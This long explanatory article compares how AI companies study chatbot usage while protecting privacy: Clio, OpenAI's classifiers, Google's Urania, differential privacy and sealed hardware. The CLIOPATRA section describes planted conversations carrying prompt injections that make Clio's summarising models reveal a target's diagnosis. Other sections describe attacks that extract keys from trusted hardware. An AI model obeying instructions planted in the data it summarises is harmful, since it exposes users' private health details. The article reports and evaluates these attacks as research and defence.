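The June report also linked usage to individuals in a way the 2024 study had not. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and matched about 9,700 people's answers to up to 20 of their sessions each. Anthropic says it used privacy-preserving methods, and the published results describe groups. But the analysis required knowing which sessions belonged to the same person, whereas the original Clio needed accounts only to check that a cluster had enough of them.

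In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let outsiders choose the research questions for the first time. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the analyses and gave the researchers only aggregated results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that staff reviewed every cluster by hand and withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

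### Categories chosen in advance

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's best-known usage study. It used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to a summary by Harvard. Software removed identifying details, and models then assigned labels from fixed lists. One list had 24 topics, and another had three kinds of intent: "asking" when the user wants information, "doing" when the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" when the user shares views or feelings and wants neither.

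No researcher saw the messages. The United Nations University describes another safeguard, a secure environment that accepted only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

OpenAI labels single messages, so it would treat the patient's chat differently than Clio would. Her request for an email would count as "doing", probably under "writing". Her last message, if sampled, would count as "expressing", so OpenAI's method could pick up the fear that Clio's summary left out. But neither label would show that she was writing about a hospital appointment.

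The study's successor is a regularly updated dataset called Signals. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the first version used 100,000 messages from each month between July 2024 and December 2025. The classifier, GPT-5 mini, received up to ten earlier messages, with each message cut off at 5,000 characters. OpenAI also added random noise to the published figures under differential privacy, which mathematically limits what the figures can reveal about any one person. By October 2026, the data ran to September 2026, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) still excluded business accounts and the coding agent Codex.

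Signals also leaves out deleted conversations, people who opted out of training, and accounts that OpenAI has deactivated or banned. These exclusions are reasonable for economic research, but they make the data a poor guide to misuse, because the worst offenders are the most likely to be missing.

According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique on the website Thoughtful Technologist, the researchers in the 2025 study compared the classifiers with human judgements on just 149 public conversations. The human judges often disagreed with each other. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on topics and only 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. When people agree so little, it isn't clear what would count as a correct classification.

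In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), Microsoft researchers tried to give their classifier more context. They had a model read all of a user's conversations and write a short profile, including the field of study if the user was a student. The model then used this profile to help classify each conversation. This should help with ambiguous chats, since a question about drug doses may mean something different when it comes from a nursing student rather than a worried parent. The data had no names attached, but a profile based on everything a person has typed reveals much more than a summary of one chat, even if only a program reads it.

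OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, has published a study of API use, *State of AI* (2026), that no single developer could have produced. OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, drawn from customers who had agreed to the analysis in return for lower prices. The researchers received only the labels. Customers who accept a discount for sharing data may differ from those who refuse. Hospitals, for example, seem unlikely to accept.

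Google's closest published counterpart to Clio is *Urania* (2025), which discovers topics instead of fixing them in advance. Unlike Clio, it uses differential privacy. In one example, it produced about 4,000 summaries and used the Gemini model to group them under roughly 70 broader headings.

### What each method misses

The most direct comparison comes from another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which applied both methods to the same 202,590 conversations. The chats came from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had agreed to share them. OpenAI's 24 topics combined distinct uses. "Practical guidance", for instance, covered questions about both symptoms and religious practice. Clustering each country's chats separately revealed health and wellness in India and Brazil, Urdu–English translation in Pakistan, and religious questions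 in Nigeria and Pakistan. The results show that a fixed list can hide uses its designers did not think to separate. They don't show how common these uses are in the four countries, because the participants did paid online tasks and were mostly young.

Tamkin and colleagues found similar gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers when they compared the classifiers' flags with Clio's clusters. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which developers would be unlikely to think of testing. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

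Fixed categories are much better for counting. Two runs of Anthropic's tool on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that has doubled in size since last year may only have different boundaries. With fixed labels, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could show that expressive conversations rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country over three years, and that the share of conversations delegating a task to ChatGPT did not grow.

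Fixed categories also work better for rare but serious subjects that someone has anticipated. Suppose 30 chats out of 100,000 are about poisoning a relative. A classifier built to detect them could count them. Clio might discard the cluster as too small, or never form it, because k-means would probably scatter the chats among larger clusters about medicines, gardening or crime fiction. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious. Anthropic now advises researchers to use classifiers to measure how common something is, and then clusters to see what each category contains.

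### How the summaries go wrong

Some detail disappears at every step. Tamkin and colleagues show this with examples from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share. One person asked for a caption about video marketing, which became digital marketing in the summary. Another asked why a team in an online game would play ranked matches while the best teams were online. The summary was accurate, but at the top of the hierarchy the chat ended up under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", from which an analyst could learn almost nothing about it.

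Each chat also goes into only one cluster, even if it covers several topics, as the patient's did. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations in its consumer app do.

A model can also invent things because the question requires an answer. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a researcher asks Claude for each user's attitude to running, and Claude might record that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise. Similarly, if a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault every time, and the clusters will then make it look as if nearly every chat has a problem. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

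The instructions also bias Claude towards finding harm, because they state that clusters which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This preference helps a safety team that would rather see a false alarm than miss something, but in a study of ordinary use it makes conversations look worse than they were. Anthropic found that legal guidance could be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The company warns researchers not to use such clusters as evidence of how often harms occur.

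For the 2024 accuracy figures, reviewers checked summaries of what each conversation was about. They did not check judgements about Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings, which some of the newer studies need. Anthropic withdrew the results of one question from the Oxford group's study of how people feel while using Claude, because the question's wording had probably produced misleading clusters. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations, but that figure depends on Claude's classification of which tasks were consequential. METR had a better check. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with developers' known times from an earlier study, and found that the two were correlated.

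Relying on one model creates another problem. Claude writes the summaries, names the clusters and rates their privacy, and it also wrote the synthetic test conversations, so a blind spot shared across those steps could go undetected. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to newer Claude models, which should improve the summaries but could make trends less reliable. If a newer model is more likely to call a task complex, a report could show tasks becoming more complex even though users are asking for the same things.

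### What outsiders can check

Because of the privacy protection, someone who doubts a result can't go back to the conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes errors hard to catch. Its own researchers can rephrase a question over several weeks until the answers look sensible. The outside groups had to practise on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

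Anthropic has published Clio's prompts, along with the aggregate results of the three outside studies. An independent researcher can build a similar system, run it on public data and look for odd conclusions in the published clusters. This is more than most companies offer, but without the chats or the value of k, outsiders cannot rerun an Anthropic study to see whether the same clusters appear. OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. Anyone can download the monthly shares, but not the messages behind them, so a critic who suspects that the classifier confuses health questions with general advice cannot count the mistakes.

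Roy Chowdhury and Garimella criticise both companies for this, but their own study also partly depends on OpenAI. They used its categories and applied them with one of its models. However, they had the conversations themselves and could check every classifier against labels assigned by people.

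## How summaries can leak, and what differential privacy guarantees

A summary that names nobody can still identify someone to a reader who already knows something about them. Suppose Anthropic published a cluster called "Help a 34-year-old woman move a scan before chemotherapy for lymphoma". A colleague who knows the woman's age and has noticed how often she leaves work for scans would learn her diagnosis.

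Counts can also leak private information. A company might regularly report how many of its current employees have ever asked its chatbot about depression. If the number drops from 12 to 11 in a month when only one employee left, anyone who knows who left can infer that this person had asked about depression. In a related example from Anthropic, a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must have been high, even though Anthropic suppresses categories that small. Anthropic treats such an inference as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

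When a tool summarizes a cluster of 50 or more chats, one person's details should normally disappear, but they can survive if the tool quotes its source material or if someone tampers with it.

### Tools that quote users

*CanaryBench* measures how much summaries leak when they quote conversations. It uses "canaries", which are invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings that a tester can search for in the output. The test used 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics, with canaries planted at a rate of 60%. A program clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting a few examples from it.

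Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had summaries that leaked at least one. Each summary quoted so little that only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, so the risk to any one person was about 3%.

No canary leaked once the tool withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and filtered out strings that looked like identifiers, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The absence of leaks is weak evidence for the filter, because some of its patterns were written to match the canaries. The test also applied both defences together, so it can't show how much either one helped. Clio paraphrases instead of quoting, so the result mostly applies to cruder tools that display sample conversations.

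### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* is a more serious challenge to Clio. Three researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google built a local copy of Clio from its published prompts and tried to extract a diagnosis from it. To avoid attacking real people, they had Claude write 100 medical chats, each mentioning a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They mixed these with samples of 1,000 real chats from WildChat.

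They gave the attacker a good deal of knowledge:

- the target's age, gender and one symptom, which a friend or colleague might know
- a list of the 47 diseases the target might have
- the models that Clio uses and its minimum cluster size
- the published cluster descriptions

The attacker can also open some accounts and chat from them, but can't see anyone else's conversations.

The attacker plants chats that resemble what the target probably wrote, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain text that the summarising models treat as instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker plants just under the minimum number of chats for a cluster to be published, so the cluster appears only if the target's chat has joined it. This minimum is meant to hide each person among other users, but here the other chats all come from the attacker.

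The researchers ran the copy with four families of models. Someone who guessed the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone would have been right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct diagnoses, with guesses where the attack failed | Targets whose diagnosis the attacker read from a summary | Share of those readings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
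| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The third column is the best measure of the leak. Claude did better than the other models, probably because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for it, but the attacker still learned the secrets of 17 of the 100 invented patients and could tell which answers to trust. When the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, the number rose to 26.

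Clio's separate layers of protection were less effective than one might expect. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries of single chats still contained the disease in 49% of cases and the patient's gender in 53%. The researchers left the final privacy rating out of the main runs and tested it afterwards on 163 clusters from which they had extracted a disease. The rating model rejected none of them and gave more than half a perfect score. Its stated reasons were that age and gender are common information and that the symptoms were generic. That reasoning holds for a stranger but not for this attacker, who already knows whom to look for.

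Human review might not help much either. In another version of the attack, the researchers hid the diagnosis in a cluster summary that looked like an ordinary request. With Claude, only about 15% of these summaries still contained the target's age, gender or symptoms, and the attack succeeded almost as often as the earlier version.

Larger samples reduced leakage. With Claude and five known symptoms, extraction succeeded in 26% of attempts with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The few diagnoses that still leaked were all correct.

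### How realistic the attack is

The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They say Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026 Anthropic said that an attack using planted conversations is possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would then have to be selected in the random sample, form a cluster and pass both automated and human review.

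*CLIOPATRA* argues that Anthropic's programme for outside researchers weakens this defence, since those researchers know the study's design in advance and could plant chats or tip off someone who would. Anthropic considered the risks of dishonest researchers and of planted chats, but only separately. The Imperial College auditors worked from clusters that Anthropic had already produced, so they could look for leaks in the finished data but couldn't test what would have happened if someone had tampered with it.

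Random sampling seems to be the strongest protection. Suppose Anthropic samples one chat in 1,000. An attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample would have to send about 49,000. Someone with many automated accounts could do that, but the target's own chat would still have only one chance in 1,000 of being selected. An attack on a particular person would therefore nearly always fail, however many chats the attacker sent. The attacker's odds improve if the target discusses the same illness every day, but they remain poor.

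This protection depends on sampling a small share of a very large number of chats. A hospital would not have this protection if it ran a similar tool on every conversation with its scheduling assistant. With perhaps 1,000 medical chats, many from people who know one another, the hospital's conditions would be close to those in which the attack worked best.

### What differential privacy promises

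Clio's protections usually work, but they are heuristic and come with no proof. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what any published result can reveal, whatever the attacker knows.

Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, use a definition that protects one person at a time. Let D be a database and D′ the same database with one person added or removed. Let M be a procedure, partly random, that turns a database into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible results,

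Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding the patient's data can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit applies to removing her data.

Suppose a report would have a 10% chance of mentioning lymphoma without her data. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so the chance with her data could be at most about 27%. An ε of 0.1 would limit it to about 11%. An ε of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000, so in this example the formula would no longer rule anything out.

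The allowance δ covers rare results for which the factor e^ε does not hold. These results can include a complete exposure, so δ has to be very small, such as one in a million.

Two properties make the definition useful. Once a result is differentially private, no further processing can weaken the guarantee, so a language model can rewrite the result freely as long as it has no access to the original data. Privacy losses also add up across results, so two reports with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2.

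The guarantee covers only what the company publishes. The company still holds the chats and runs the procedure on them, unless it uses something like sealed hardware. The guarantee also doesn't prevent readers from drawing conclusions about people in general. If a report shows that most chemotherapy patients ask about nausea, a reader who knows a chemotherapy patient can guess that she asked about it too, but could have made the same guess from the report even if the patient had never used a chatbot.

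### Why a topic needs about 14 people

Adding random noise to each count is not enough to protect privacy when the topics come from the data. If only one person has asked about a very rare disease, listing the disease reveals that somebody asked about it, even if the count is inaccurate.

One solution is to fix the list of topics in advance and publish a noisy count for every one, including those that nobody raised. The other is to add noise to the counts and withhold every topic whose noisy count falls below a threshold. Researchers first used the second method to release search queries, and *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular approach.

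To find the threshold, suppose each person counts once, in a single topic. The procedure adds Laplace noise, a random number that is as likely to be negative as positive and is rarely large. The probability that it exceeds a positive number t is ½·e^(−εt). A topic with one person passes a threshold τ only if the noise exceeds τ − 1. Setting the probability of that equal to δ gives

½·e^(−ε(τ − 1)) = δ, so τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

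With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14.1. The chance that a topic appears then depends on how many people raised it:

| People who raised the topic | Chance that it appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 5 | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 12 | 6% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 40 | Almost certain |

A stricter ε hides more small topics. With ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 132, so the topic with 40 people would almost never appear.

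Clio's minimum, which the attack assumed to be 50, has no randomness, so an attacker who plants 49 chats and sees the cluster appear knows for certain that another chat joined it. The noisy threshold of 14 is lower, but it leaves the attacker uncertain. If an attacker plants 13 accounts in a topic, the topic appears 16% of the time without the target and 44% with the target, a ratio of e. An attacker who began with even odds that the target was there, and then saw the topic published, could be only 73% sure.

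Even the best method would rarely publish small topics. Desfontaines and colleagues calculated the highest probability of publication that the definition allows when each person has one topic. By their formula, a topic with 12 people could appear about 9% of the time instead of 6%. They also show that with δ = 0, no procedure could publish a topic learned from the data.

### One conversation or 500

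The example above counted people. If it counted conversations, a man who had asked about his rare disease 500 times would push the topic far over the threshold by himself. Each conversation would still have the promised protection, since removing one would leave 499. But the man would have almost none, because the permitted change is multiplied by e^ε for each conversation removed. With ε = 1, the total factor for all 500 would be e^500.

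Damien Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, explains the usual remedy, which is to count distinct users instead of records, so that one person's 500 chats on a topic count once. The procedure also limits how many topics each person can affect, keeps a random selection of that person's topics within the limit, and increases the noise to match the limit.

If each person can count towards five topics, and the procedure simply divides ε and δ equally among them, the threshold in the example rises from 14 to about 75. A topic with 40 people, which was almost certain to appear before, would now almost never appear. Regular reports weaken the privacy guarantee, because a person who appears in 12 monthly reports with an ε of 1 each has a combined ε of up to 12.

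*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) applies the same idea to written reports. The method begins with a list of concepts fixed in advance. Each document can add a total weight of at most 1, spread over a few concepts. A program adds up the weights from all of a user's documents, scales the total down if it exceeds a cap, combines the results across users, and adds noise. A language model writes a report from the noisy figures, and another program checks that every claim matches them.

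Razeghi tested the protection for whole users on Amazon and Yelp reviews, so it's unclear how well it would work on chats, which are often longer and more varied. Because the method uses a fixed list, it also can't discover a topic that nobody expected.

### Urania, step by step

Google's *Urania* does discover topics, and it adds noise at several points:

1. A Gemini model describes each conversation in a sentence of up to 20 words, and an embedding model turns the sentence into a point. There is no noise yet, because none of this leaves the system.
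2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, so that no single chat has much influence on where they lie. Each chat then joins the nearest centre.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of chats in each remaining cluster, Gemini picks up to five keywords per chat from a list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
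5. Gemini writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

The patient's chat might contribute "appointment", "email" and "healthcare". "Chemotherapy" could reach the description only if it was on the list and had one of the highest noisy counts in the cluster. A planted chat that manipulated the model's output in step 4 could change only its own five keywords, and the model that writes the description never receives the chat.

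The list of keywords also needs protection if it comes from private chats. Google tried one list based on the public WildChat data and others drawn from the chats under study. It protected those drawn from the chats under study with a noisy threshold like the one above.

The values of ε add up across the steps. At Google's "high privacy" setting, clustering uses 2, keyword counts 1, cluster sizes 1 and the keyword list 1. The total of 5 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to 148. At the "very low privacy" setting, the total is 17 and the factor is about 24 million. Even the strongest setting is much looser than the worked example.

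The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, rather than all of a user's conversations together. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), Google's introduction to Urania, describes ε as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions", but that is true only of users with one conversation each. The research paper is clearer about this, and leaves the protection of whole users to future work.

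### What the noise costs

Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so Google built a simplified version without privacy guarantees and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chats. Google then checked how many of the topics in the simplified version's summaries also appeared in Urania's. It also had a language model choose which of two summaries described a conversation better.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics preserved | Comparisons that favoured Urania |
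|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | None | 91% | Not reported |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% | 64% |

Writing summaries from keywords loses few topics by itself, since the version without noise preserved 91% of them. Noise causes most of the loss, which *Urania* attributes largely to the clustering step. As ε shrinks, the program finds fewer usable cluster centres and places many of them badly. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Google could not tell which topics had disappeared, so it does not know whether they were mainly unusual ones.

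Knop and Liu present the model's preference for private summaries as a surprise in Urania's favour, but it probably reflects the model's judging more than Urania's quality. The preference hardly changed while the share of topics preserved fell from 72% to 8%. When a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The simplified Clio put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". No people judged the summaries, and the paper suggests that people might notice the loss of detail more than a model did.

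Google's test of resistance to attack is not very informative either. The researchers invented 100 conversations and ran each system on them 200 times, with one sensitive conversation present in half the runs. They then used a simple detector to predict from the summaries whether the sensitive conversation had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection", but with 200 runs a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

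*CLIOPATRA* is a better test, because its attack is known to work on Clio. The researchers ran it against a version of Urania they had deliberately weakened, for instance by putting every possible disease on the keyword list. With ε = 25 and Claude models, only 48% of the diagnoses the attacker read from the summaries were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise sometimes put a random disease in a summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the diagnosis it gave. With ε = 50, the share of correct diagnoses rose to 65% for Claude and 100% for Qwen.

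The formula guarantees almost nothing at an ε of 25, so noise can evidently be more useful in practice than the worst case suggests. The guarantee makes a leak less likely or less believable, by an amount that depends on ε. Knop and Liu overstate this when they write that it makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. Peter Kairouz of Google, one of *CLIOPATRA*'s three authors, also helped write *Urania*, though the attack results at ε = 50 reflect poorly on *Urania*.

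### Detail or proof

The best argument for heuristic protection is that it lets researchers learn more. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports an early finding from the Oxford group that people tended to become more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. A description built from 200 common keywords could hardly express that. Heuristic systems can also keep a topic that covers 60 out of a quarter of a million chats, while Urania's clustering step would probably lose it.

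The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* notes that losing rare categories is often not a big problem, because rare answers are more likely to be meaningless. That is reasonable for a survey of favourite colours, but much less so for a company looking for rare misuse. *CLIOPATRA* adds that the noise often reduces accuracy most for results about under-represented groups.

The best argument for a formal guarantee is that nobody can take back a published dataset. Anthropic has publicly released the clusters from its pilot, and they will still be available when attackers have better models and know more about the people in them. A heuristic has to withstand every future attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while a mathematical bound holds whatever method the attacker uses. Heuristics also depend on how a particular model follows its instructions, so changing the model can weaken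 them without anyone noticing.

Google itself has not yet resolved this conflict. *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) discusses the limitations and operational challenges of applying Urania in real settings. For ATLAS, its 2026 study of how people use Gemini, Google relied on redaction and machine-written summaries, which *CLIOPATRA* classes as heuristic.

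Companies have little excuse not to use differential privacy for counts over a fixed list of topics. With ε = 1 and each person counted once, the noise changes a count by at most 3 about 95% of the time, which is negligible for a topic with 10,000 people. OpenAI already adds noise to its published usage figures.

For written descriptions of new topics, current evidence favours heuristics if a company has a huge number of chats, samples a small share of them, sets high minimum sizes and keeps the dates secret until the study is over. Higher minimums will not stop an attacker from planting chats, but the attacker will have to plant more of them.

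Neither approach suits the hospital with 1,000 chats. Differential privacy would leave it with a few vague topics, and a heuristic system would expose its patients to people who know them. For especially sensitive subjects, *CanaryBench* suggests that organisations consider publishing only aggregate statistics and no cluster summaries. The hospital could still let a few staff bound by medical confidentiality read the detailed results.

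## Analysis inside sealed hardware

Differential privacy limits what readers can learn from a published figure, but the company that calculated it may still hold every chat on servers where staff could read it. To prevent that, a company can analyse the chats inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Google combines both methods in a system called "provably private insights", which it announced in October 2025 and uses to study voice recordings from its Pixel phones.

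### How a company locks itself out

Cloud companies run many virtual machines (separate software computers) on one server. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read all their memory, and so can anyone with administrator rights over it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server chips prevent this. A small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts the machine's private data before writing it to memory, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

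Encryption doesn't show which program is running inside, and that program could be sending everything to the company's staff. Remote attestation deals with this problem. As the virtual machine starts, the security processor calculates a fingerprint of its initial code, which changes if even one byte of the code does. The running program can then request a signed report, which includes the following:

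| In the report | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Which code the machine started with |
| Policy | Whether debugging, which could expose the contents, is off |
| Firmware version | Whether the chip has known security flaws |
| 64 bytes chosen by the program | Often a fingerprint of its encryption key, so that others can send it data only it can read |
| Signature | That the report came from a genuine AMD chip |

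The signing key derives from secrets that AMD builds into each chip. Whoever receives the report checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. To know the expected fingerprint, they need to build the program from its source code and get the same result, byte for byte.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program with a serious flaw still gets a valid report, and the report can't show whether someone broke into the machine after startup.

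### A voice note's route through the system

Suppose the patient dictates a note on a Pixel phone, reminding herself to ring the hospital about Thursday's scan because her chemotherapy starts on Wednesday. Google's Recorder app transcribes the note. If she has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the app may upload the transcript for analysis (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*).

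The phone first gets a key to encrypt the transcript from Google's key management service, which itself runs in a TEE. The phone checks the service's attestation and makes sure that the service's software appears in a public, tamper-resistant log (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). It then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the transcript and the privacy settings they must use. The policy must also be in the log, so Google can't secretly give one phone a weaker policy than the others.

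Google now holds a file it can't open. To analyse a batch of files, it starts the processing programs in their own TEEs, and they request decryption keys from the key service. The key service checks their attestation reports and releases keys only to programs that the policy allows. The phone therefore has to verify only the key service, which checks the processing programs.

Inside the TEE, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, reads the transcript and answers a question set by Google's analysts, such as "What topic is being discussed?" For this note, the answer might be "reminder". The program processes each upload separately and resets the model afterwards, so someone else's planted recording can't change how the model reads hers.

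Another program counts the answers, limits how much each upload can contribute and adds random noise. It withholds categories whose noisy totals are too small. In an example from *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026), analysts would see the totals for reminders and business meetings, but not for alien encounters.

The access policy also limits how often Google can use an upload, and the key service records each use. If Google restarted the service to erase that record, it would also lose the decryption keys. But the policy doesn't have to specify which question analysts ask, so they can change it often. Even a question designed to single out the patient would produce only noisy totals.

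### Privacy settings, scale and products

For its published example from Recorder, Google set ε to 1, which is much stricter than the totals of 5 to 17 it tested for *Urania*.

Google's accounts differ on whether the guarantee covers a user (Lagzdin and Ramage) or a single upload from a device (Cheu and colleagues). Both can be true if each phone uploads only once per analysis. If a phone uploaded ten times, its owner would have much weaker protection. Google plans to have the servers group uploads by user and period, so that the guarantee no longer depends on when phones upload.

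Google first used this technology, which it calls confidential federated analytics, in its Gboard phone keyboard. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Gboard uses it to find words that many people type but the phone's dictionary lacks. Google is also bringing a newer version to SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content.

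Cheu and colleagues designed the system to handle billions of uploads a day, but analysis with a language model is much harder to scale. According to Tandon, as of June 2026 Google ran this analysis only on ordinary processors, in batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs. Gemma 3 4B has about four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is far weaker than the models behind the leading chatbots. Limits on speed and memory make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters.

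Google wants to move this work to Nvidia's H100 chips and its own TPUs, which are built for AI. It already has a sealed system for TPUs, called Private AI Compute. Google says administrators can't access the programs running in it. Faster chips would let Google cluster recordings with differential privacy, as *Urania* does with chats.

### Choosing questions without seeing the data

Google's analysts have to choose their questions without first reading transcripts to find out what is worth asking. They don't have to list every category in advance, because the system can also publish labels that the model generates, provided enough uploads share them. But a question about topics won't reveal a problem such as Recorder repeatedly getting drug names wrong.

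Even technical settings, such as the limit on how much one upload can add to the totals, are hard to choose. A limit that is too low distorts the totals, and one that is too high makes the program add more noise than necessary. With earlier versions, analysts had to work out a limit from similar data, if they could find any. The current system sets aside a random share of the uploads and uses differential privacy to estimate a suitable limit from them.

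A badly worded question is a bigger problem because Google, unlike Anthropic, can't rephrase it and try again on the same data. The sample policy that Cheu and colleagues published allows each upload to be used only once, so a second attempt would need new recordings. If Gemma filed the patient's note under business meetings, nobody could open the note and notice the mistake. Google could test questions on invented or donated recordings, but those may differ from what people really record.

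### Attacks on the hardware

Google's system is supposed to protect the patient from Google, which owns the servers, controls the hypervisor and can open the machines. It therefore has to withstand a more powerful attacker than most security systems do.

The best known of several physical attacks published in 2025 is TEE.fail, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in October, weeks after two similar attacks on older memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device costing less than $1,000 that fits between a server's memory modules and their slots and records the encrypted traffic. Server chips from Intel and AMD always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers were able to work out the secret key that a fully updated Intel machine used for attestation by matching repeated patterns. They could then forge attestation reports for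 programs running without protection. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

Intel told the researchers that a software update can't fix the encryption, and both chip makers consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. That is reassuring about outside attackers but not about Google, which employs the guards at its own data centres. Asad and colleagues explain that this kind of protection is designed to work even if the company misuses its control of the hypervisor, but it depends on the company not tampering with the hardware.

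Other attacks need only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked AMD's Milan chips, the first generation with this protection. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. The chip stores its root secret in fuses that were protected against reading but not writing. A fuse can change only from 0 to 1, so the researchers set one to 1, restarted the machine and checked whether the signing key had changed. If it had, the fuse had been 0. After 256 rounds they had the whole secret and could forge reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. Anyone who relies on attestation could refuse reports from Milan chips, but those servers would then need to be replaced.

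Whoever runs the hypervisor can also learn a lot without breaking any encryption, because the hypervisor can track which parts of memory a program uses and when. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) tested the counting code that Google uses in Gboard. They fed it nine copies of "normal.com" and then one more address. If the last address was "embarrassing.com", the program created a new entry, and its pattern of memory use visibly changed. In a simplified version of the code, with 99 planted entries, a statistical model could tell the two cases apart every time.

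Differential privacy on the published totals can't prevent this leak, because the attacker watches the calculation itself. Adding random dummy entries largely hid the difference in one stage of the program but not in the other. The code's maintainers acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protection.

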